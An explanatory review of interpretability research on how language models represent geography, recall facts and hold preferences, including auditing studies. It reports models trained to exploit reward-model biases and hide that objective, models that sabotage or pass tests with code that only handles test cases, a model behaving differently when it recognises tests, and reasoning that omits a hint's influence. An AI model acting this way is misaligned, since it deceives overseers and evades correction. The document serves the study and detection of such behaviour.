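In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. The cities appeared only as arbitrary codes such as "c_1234", so the transformers couldn't locate them from word associations such as British spellings or tropical diseases. They never received any coordinates, yet a transformer trained on seven such tasks arranged its activations in the shape of a world map. Park could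 see the map in the activations' main directions of variation, without training a probe to look for coordinates.

The cities' layout can be worked out from the answers themselves, which makes the result less surprising. On a flat surface, distances to three known points that don't lie on one line are enough to fix a position. The experiment shows that predicting the next token can lead a network to recover a layout that its training data only imply. The form of the layout depended on the task. Networks that learned only angles arranged the cities on a two-dimensional surface, while those that learned only distances arranged them in thread-like structures. A linear probe could still recover coordinates from most of the single-task networks.

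Park then invented 100 cities on an "Atlantis" in the Atlantic Ocean and trained the seven-task network on questions about them. Training on angles also helped it answer the other kinds of question about Atlantis, while training on distances helped only with distances. A probe fitted to the old cities typically misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when distance was one of the two tasks used to teach them as when it was not. The network had learned usable facts about Atlantis but had not stored them in the same map as the old cities. When Atlantis was part of the original training, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the errors.

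A probe of a language model's map can therefore miss information that the model uses in some answers. Even if the map is tidy, new facts may not be added to it. But these networks are small and were trained entirely on geometry, and Park notes that the findings may not extend to large models trained on ordinary text.

### General language models given a city to learn

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general language models on a more local scale. They trained three models on text from Airbnb listings to describe the surroundings of locations in Los Angeles and London. They then tested the models both on locations in the training data and on locations in regions they had withheld. A model could do well on the training locations by memorising descriptions, but in the withheld regions it had to infer what a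 place is like from other parts of the city.

They compared two main ways of supplying the location. One wrote out the coordinates as text. This hides which points are close together, since nearby coordinates can have different digits and distant ones can share many. The other used a separate encoder to turn the coordinates into a list of numbers designed to preserve distance, direction and scale. The table gives similarity in meaning to the real descriptions for Los Angeles, where higher is better:

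| Model | Known locations, text | Known locations, encoder | Withheld regions, text | Withheld regions, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.5582 | 0.5562 | 0.5329 | 0.5524 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5623 | 0.5536 | 0.5345 | 0.5432 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.5567 | 0.5524 | 0.5423 | 0.5453 |

Text was slightly better for memory and the encoder was better for new regions, though the encoder's advantage for Gemma was only 0.003, which could easily be noise. Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.5213 in withheld regions, so the models had learned something more general than copying a neighbour. But people designed the encoder's spatial layout, so we can learn little from its success about whether a language model forms one from text.

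The untrained versions are more relevant to that question. Chu and colleagues grouped these models' activations, plotted the groups on a map of the city, and saw little spatial pattern. On known locations in Los Angeles, the untrained models also scored slightly below a baseline that returned a random listing's description. I would expect that low score even from a model with some local knowledge, because the random descriptions have the style of an Airbnb listing and the model's own may not. The lack of spatial grouping is better evidence, although it concerns points within a city rather than the names of places around the world.

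De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, did find features in Mistral-7B with spatial patterns at the scale of countries. They gave the model the names of populated places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states, and tested whether nearby places produced similar internal values. But each prompt also named the place's province, state or part of the United Kingdom, so neighbouring places often shared words as well as a location. As with the probes, some of the pattern may come from information about which group a place belongs to.

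### What a map could explain about a preference

General language models clearly hold a lot of information about where places are. Llama's activations identify countries well and contain some finer geographic ordering that averaged word vectors lack. The evidence for a single coordinate system covering the whole world is much weaker.

Researchers could test whether a model uses such a system by asking it whether Canberra is north or south of Brisbane, then shifting Canberra's activations along the probe's latitude direction. If the model uses that direction, a large enough shift should reverse its preference between "north" and "south" without changing its answers about Canberra's population or country. One control would be a shift of the same size in a random direction. Another would be a shift along a direction that distinguishes Australia from countries further north, because making the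 model represent Canberra as outside Australia could change the answer even if the model doesn't use latitude.

Some preferences may not need a map. For example, a model would only need to know which country each person lives in to produce the exchange rates between lives in different countries. A map would also help little with the preference for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" over the same sentence with "Sydney", because even perfect coordinates for both cities would not show which one is the capital. The probe would also often fail to separate the two cities, since they are about 250 km apart and its median error on Llama is 758 km.

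## How a model retrieves a geographic fact

If a model prefers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" because the sentence is true, some part of the network must supply the fact. To explain the preference, we then have to explain how "Australia" and "capital" in the text lead to "Canberra" in the activations. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of recall in language models that complete a sentence, where the preference for Canberra over Sydney is a difference between two logits. A reward model's task is slightly different because the text already contains the city's name. The model could recall Australia's capital and compare it with that name, or it could start from "Canberra" and recall that it is a capital. Experiments on sentence completion mainly test recall from the country to the city.

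### Facts as entries in a lookup table

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), an influential early account of recall, argued that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and that the network looks them up at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower".

Their evidence came from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran a language model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's vectors, which made the right answer much less likely. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, noise on "Australia" lowers it to 0.05, and restoring one state raises it to 0.35. The effect of that state is the increase from 0.05 to 0.35, or 0.30.

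They also tried to change facts by editing the weights, for example to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. An MLP ends with a matrix W, which turns an internal vector k into the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream. If k represents the Eiffel Tower and v* is an output that makes the model answer "Rome", the smallest change to W that produces v* is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

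The actual method corrects for how common different inputs are. Without that correction, the edit changes the output for another subject with vector q by (v* − Wk)(k·q)/(k·k). If (k·q)/(k·k) were 0.2 for the Louvre, the Louvre would receive a fifth of the push towards Rome.

A good edit should therefore carry over to rephrased questions and leave neighbouring facts alone. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, inserted the new fact every time but led to wrong answers on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. The matrix edit did well on both rephrased questions and neighbouring facts. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they knew where and how the model stores facts.

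However, an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't normally hold the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) pointed out that many studies had confirmed a location by editing it, without checking whether stronger localisation predicted better edits or whether another location would have worked better. It found that causal tracing results did not predict where editing worked best.

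The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose layer 18 normally writes the signal for Canberra. An edit to layer 6 could write a strong signal for Sydney into the same stream, and later layers might respond to that instead. The edit would change the answer even though layer 6 never stored the capital. The two studies are also compatible if both of these are true: editing middle layers works best on average, and tracing a particular fact doesn't identify the best layer for editing it.

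Even if we correctly identified which layer holds a network's facts about Australia, most of the explanation would be missing. We would still need to explain how the network selects Canberra when the question is about the capital and Sydney when it is about the largest city.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a prompt and an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

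They begin by building a replacement model, a copy of the network in which features take over the work of the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder's features only describe an activation, but these features predict what the MLPs will add to the stream. Each one reads the stream x at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

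Here a is the list of feature activations, ŷ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

The researchers then fit the copy to a single prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values in the original run. The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The researchers also fix the numbers by which the network divides the stream to rescale it, at every layer. With both fixed, the input to each feature t is a simple sum over earlier nodes s:

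$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. To make it readable, the researchers remove the weaker nodes and arrows and group related features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also contribute directly to the Austin features, bypassing the Texas features.

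Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" receives a total input of 5.0, with 2.0 from Texas, 1.2 from the features for naming a capital, 0.6 directly from Dallas and 1.2 from error nodes. The route through Texas and the shortcut from Dallas both contribute, and the 24% of the input that comes from error nodes is unexplained.

Since the graph describes the copy, the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to completions that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

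This is strong evidence that Haiku can use the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. It is weaker evidence about how much Haiku normally relies on that step, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. In our example, setting the Texas features to zero would lower the total from 5.0 to 3.0, but reversing their sign would lower it to 1.0. An intervention that strong could overcome the shortcut even if the answer normally depended largely on it.

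Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also automatic, because the intervention holds a range of layers fixed and its effects on other features within that range have to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### How much of the computation the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as a biased sample of successes and say that even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

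Without error nodes, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer language model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time. In Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Smaller graphs also leave more out. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features rather than errors, and they count anything removed from the graph as an error. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. This trade-off would remain even if the features were perfect.

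Error nodes have no inputs and no labels, so tracing stops when it reaches one. The researchers attribute them partly to dictionaries that are too small to hold every concept the model represents. Graphs for obscure capitals therefore probably rely on error nodes more than the graph for Austin does, although neither paper tests this.

The fixed attention patterns are a bigger problem for explaining preferences. The graph includes the information that attention moves between positions, but not why it was moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. In the graph, this choice came from a feature for text following "(B)", but the graph didn't show how the network had identified 1945 as correct. Further work found three features that were active on correct answers and influenced the choice, but the researchers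 could only guess at much of the mechanism. Many studies measure preferences by asking for a letter in this way. If we asked Haiku whether Australia's capital is (A) Sydney or (B) Canberra, the graph would probably miss the step that decides the answer.

The replacement model can also hide steps. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. If the original network does reinforce these features over several layers, the simpler graph describes it wrongly.

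The graphs still predict the effects of interventions better than direct attribution does, because they include indirect paths. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the rank correlation between the measured effects and the graph's predictions was 0.72. But the predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers after the change.

It is also hard to test whether one circuit handles many facts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The group of features that promotes naming a capital might likewise contain different features for Austin, Canberra and Wellington, so finding a similar-looking graph for each city wouldn't show that the network uses the same routine.

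### Swapping the unspoken step

A later study tested intermediate steps on many more prompts and in newer Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Adding that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later in the text. To find the directions at layer ℓ, they calculate

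$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

which is the average effect of a small change in the stream at position t on the final stream at that position or a later one, t′. The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying the stream by J and then applying the model's usual output layer gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens skips the multiplication by J and works less well in earlier layers.

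When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream. For example, if the stream contained 4 units along the spider direction and 1 along the ant direction, they would change these to 1 and 4 and leave the rest of the vector alone. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

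They repeated this on 50 factual prompts with a known unspoken step. The swap produced the answer matching the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the result extends beyond the Dallas example, at least in this family of models. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or the lens may have captured its representation of the intermediate concept poorly.

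Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping answers, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model represents the animal first and uses it to find the number of legs. If the intermediate swaps had succeeded because the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

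*J-Space*, a blog post about the study, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. The reproduction makes the method easier for others to check, but a small example is little evidence of how often the same kind of step occurs in other models.

### The single step from country to capital

The Dallas prompt is a good test because it has a named intermediate concept, Texas, that researchers can look for and replace. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" has no such step. In the Dallas graph, the knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas is spread over a few arrows. Researchers can measure each arrow's strength, but the arrows don't break the recall into smaller steps.

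Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence about simpler recall. They replaced "France" with "China" in the streams for prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent instead, so it seems to use one representation of the country to answer several kinds of question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries.

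The same study classes one-step recall as automatic, meaning it doesn't depend on the word directions the lens finds. Removing the ten most active directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected a multiple-choice test of knowledge. However, accuracy fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Recognising Canberra among several options may therefore involve different processing from producing it without options, which matters for reward models because they read an answer that is already there. The procedure also didn't remove directions for the model's ten most likely output words, which for our sentence would probably include both "Canberra" and "Sydney".

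The most detailed example of one-step recall in the circuit-tracing papers is about sport. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route started from the words "plays" and "sport" and promoted the names of sports in general. The other started from "Michael Jordan" and promoted basketball. Suppressing either route greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other route. It was less clear how the name leads to the information about basketball. The researchers grouped together a complex set of features for Jordan, including some for other celebrities and some that also respond to unrelated ideas.

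A preference for Canberra could arise in a similar way. Suppose features for Australia add 3 to the logit for "Sydney" and 2 to the logit for "Canberra", while features for capitals add 2 to "Canberra" and nothing to "Sydney". The model then prefers Canberra by 4 to 3, without a separate entry that joins Australia, capital and Canberra. If this account is right, suppressing the capital features should reverse the preference, because Sydney would then lead by 3 to 2. If the network instead uses a feature for the combination of Australia and capital, suppressing that feature alone should reverse the preference.

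An explanation must also cover how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that discourages "Austin" when it is already the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate confidence, but are unsure of their exact role. A full account of why the model prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" by a particular margin would have to include features that suppress the right answer as well as those that support it.

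### Whether full reverse-engineering is realistic

Much of how a model retrieves even a single capital remains unexplained, and some researchers have stopped trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses narrower problems and measures progress by whether a method solves a specific task.

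The post gives several reasons to doubt that near-complete reverse-engineering is within reach. Dictionary methods still make large errors, with no sign that these will disappear. Because of self-repair, experiments can't cleanly isolate what a component does. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on many passes through the network. The team still sees the ambitious goal as one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more with practical work.

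Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, uses the same case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

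OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the larger goal in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. Two explanations can predict the same behaviour while describing different computations, and Gao argues that looking inside the network can tell them apart much faster than more behavioural tests can. Understanding why a method works also gives some warning of when it will fail, which matters because future models may differ greatly from current ones.

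Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for completing a sentence with the right person's name. It included more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. But they do this by training new models to have simple circuits, so the result doesn't show that existing models can be explained as simply. Gao acknowledges this, and also that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised.

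One commenter on Gao's post objects that full understanding is impossible even for a single question. To be certain why a model answered as it did, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate the explanation. For the answer "Canberra", that would mean tracing the route from Australia to its capital and showing that nothing else in the network changes the result. Good evidence short of proof might be enough, but the commenter thinks self-repair makes even good evidence difficult to get. The commenter still wants some researchers to pursue the ambitious approaches, because these are more likely to produce new tools.

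Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also disagree about how science advances. One argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so requiring a practical goal in advance may prevent important discoveries. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements.

The evidence from circuit tracing favours the DeepMind team's view of what is achievable soon. But solving a practical problem can leave us unable to explain why a model behaves as it does. Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices between tasks with one direction, but still could not explain how Gemma normally makes those choices. The two approaches are most alike when the practical task is a test of understanding, which the DeepMind post allows for. For example, researchers could use a proposed circuit to predict which small change to a prompt would make a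 model switch its answer from Canberra to Sydney, and then try that change.

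## Tests in which the cause of the preference is known

Researchers can't check an explanation of why a real model prefers one output to another against a known answer. They can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular bias. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the bias is, and compare the investigator's answer with the bias they trained. They can also ask the model to describe its own bias.

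Suppose a developer trains our invented reward model to favour city names beginning with C, and the model then scores the Canberra sentence 2 points above the Sydney sentence. If an investigator reports that the model rewards true statements about capitals, we can mark that explanation wrong. The developer still has to check that training produced the intended rule, for example by testing whether the model also scores Cairns above Sydney.

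### A model with 52 planted biases

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to write whatever a biased reward model would score highly, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the procedure on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and released the resulting model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

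The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that claimed reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and answers that give a country's population in brackets. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer responses that exploited many of these biases over responses that exploited few. (The original study used imitation and reinforcement learning at this stage.) They left five biases out of this training, but the model began to exploit those more often too, so it had learned something more general than the individual biases it was trained to exploit. Finally, they trained it to conceal this behaviour when questioned, after which it almost never admitted to it, even when the questioner already knew about it.

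Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three found its hidden objective. Some of the evidence came from behavioural tests that avoid addressing the model as an assistant. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. Neither method worked on the replication.

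The original audit also used a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the invented documents. For the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made one and looked at the twenty most active features on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. One was active on the documents describing the biases and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a needless decimal place or by recommending a film. This suggests that the network had linked the habits to a common idea. But in the unmodified Llama model the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would have misled an investigator. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

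Training-data search helped most clearly when AI agents replaced the human teams. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a tool that searches the training data by meaning found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers found that the interpretability tools and the search were both key to success, but the agent had been developed using this same test, which may have inflated the results. The search also had a rare advantage because the training data described the biases in plain English. No such documents exist for a preference that emerges from thousands of human comparisons.

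### Fourteen behaviours planted in four ways

To find out which tools work more generally, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and taught concealment by two methods, which gave 56 models. They report that, before learning concealment, the models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of tests and those trained on documents in about 51%. The stronger concealment method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

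An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool used another language model to write varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on models trained on documents with the weaker form of concealment. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

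The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The plain-text tool had a success rate of over 80% on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, probably because such models tend to write more of those documents. We can infer little from that rate about how well the tool would work on a preference with another origin.

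Useful evidence also didn't always lead to the right answer. Some of the models wrote code that handled only the test cases and presented it as a complete solution. For one of these models, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. On another model, which opposed AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, while two of the tools that generate varied prompts reached 15.

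Much of the difficulty comes from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an automated agent a blind test with five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and two were harmless. The person and the agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models.

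### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An investigator who also has the model from before the bias was planted can look for what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran both versions on ordinary web text and calculated the change in the logit of every token v in every context x:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

They recorded the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position and counted how often each token appeared, covering 30,000 positions with their default settings. On the replicated model with 52 biases, the resulting tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and the names of several chemical elements appeared because one bias concerned atomic numbers. With Spanish and multilingual text, the tokens included words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

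A token often gives only the subject of a bias. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, ranked fifth, but the bias was against one particular construction in Kotlin code. The researchers matched tokens to a full list of known biases, which is much easier than working out an unknown bias from a token.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour. Adding these weights to the AuditBench models gave the investigating agent a success rate of 59%. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper's figure for its best tool is 58.0%, so the advantage may be very small.

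On the model with 52 biases, answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. The adapter's answers never revealed that the model was aiming for high reward scores, which was why it had the other habits. The adapter also falsely described deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of responses from models that weren't trained to underperform, compared with 33.0% of responses from two models that were. *WaXup* (2026) found that adapters trained in the usual way also overfit, quickly memorising their training models. Adding merged copies of those models to the training made the adapters' reports on AuditBench more accurate.

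### Asking a model for its decision weights

A planted preference can also have a known strength. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight ω between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the larger total,

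$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

where o is the option's scaled value on each attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for quiet and −20 for ceiling height, and the other attributes are equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 44, one with 0.4 and 1 scores 4, and Macbeth takes the first. The models saw 50 such choices for each character but never saw the weights.

The researchers had each model make new choices and used them to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in a separate conversation how heavily it weighted each attribute. In a second experiment, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. A third experiment used new characters with no planted weights, for whom the models relied on their own assumptions.

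| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted weights and reports, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

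For GPT-4o, the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights before training in self-report and 55% afterwards. Common sense can't explain this accuracy, because the weights were random and the original models' reports were nearly useless. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation for accurate reports of the unplanted weights. An assumption that most people like quiet flats would probably lead a model both to choose quiet flats and to report that quiet matters, even if the report used no information about how the model chooses.

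Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may have separately taught the models to choose by certain weights and to state similar ones. A stronger test would change the weight on ceiling height by intervening on the activations, then check whether the weight the model reports changed to match.

### Whether written reasoning mentions the real cause

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may take this as an explanation of the answer. Researchers test whether it is one by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is (B) Canberra, but changes to (A) Sydney when the prompt adds that a professor favours A. We then know that the hint caused the change. If the written reasoning covers Sydney's size and history but not the professor's view, it leaves out that cause.

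Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young used the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Hints changed 10,276 answers across 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates for these answers ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

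These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it, but an answer is usually shorter than the reasoning, and a keyword may appear when a model repeats the question.

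*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to recall arguments for Sydney, and those arguments might then lead it to its answer. Its written reasoning would correctly report the arguments and omit only what prompted them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then go on writing reasoning that no longer affects it. If that reasoning happened to mention the hint, the hint test would wrongly count it as faithful.

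### Natural preferences with many weak causes

A method that finds planted causes may still fail on natural preferences. Planted biases are usually strong and easy to state, and researchers add them through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, easy-to-interpret part of a network, which could make their models easier to audit than models whose behaviour has more diffuse origins.

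Suppose our invented reward gap of 2 comes from forty small causes of 0.05 each, such as the rarity of the name, its length and the words that usually surround it. Removing any one of them leaves a gap of 1.95 and lowers the predicted chance that a judge prefers Canberra from 88.1% to 87.5%. An investigator with ten guesses could be right every time and still explain only a quarter of the gap.

Researchers know the whole origin of a preference only when they planted its cause, but they can check part of an explanation for natural behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring what changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and test possible causes. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers.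 When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses made the error.

The researchers then asked a second agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Some versions of the agent could use one of three tools that read activations, including a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. The tools usually detected the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions from one tool that puts activations into words included this link in only 0.6% of cases.

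This is the most direct evidence that success with planted causes may not carry over to causes that were not planted. However, the researchers excluded steering and activation patching, which would have let the agent run something close to the real experiment. We can also infer little from this evidence about preferences with many weak causes. An edit counted as a cause only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as a non-cause if the change was 15 points or less. Each of our forty small causes would therefore count as a non-cause.

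Hint tests may have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts (2026) in which a method for making models' explanations more faithful gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints, but only 2 on a more general set.

Tests with planted causes are therefore more useful for showing that a method fails than for showing that it works. If a method can't find one strong bias that has not been deliberately hidden, we have little reason to trust it to find many weak ones. A more demanding test would plant many small biases of known size in a reward model and score an explanation by how much of the difference in reward between two outputs it attributed to the right biases.

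Even then, the answer key would not cover how the network computes a planted preference. In our example, we would know that the reward model favours city names beginning with C, but not whether it detects the first letter or has memorised a list of cities.
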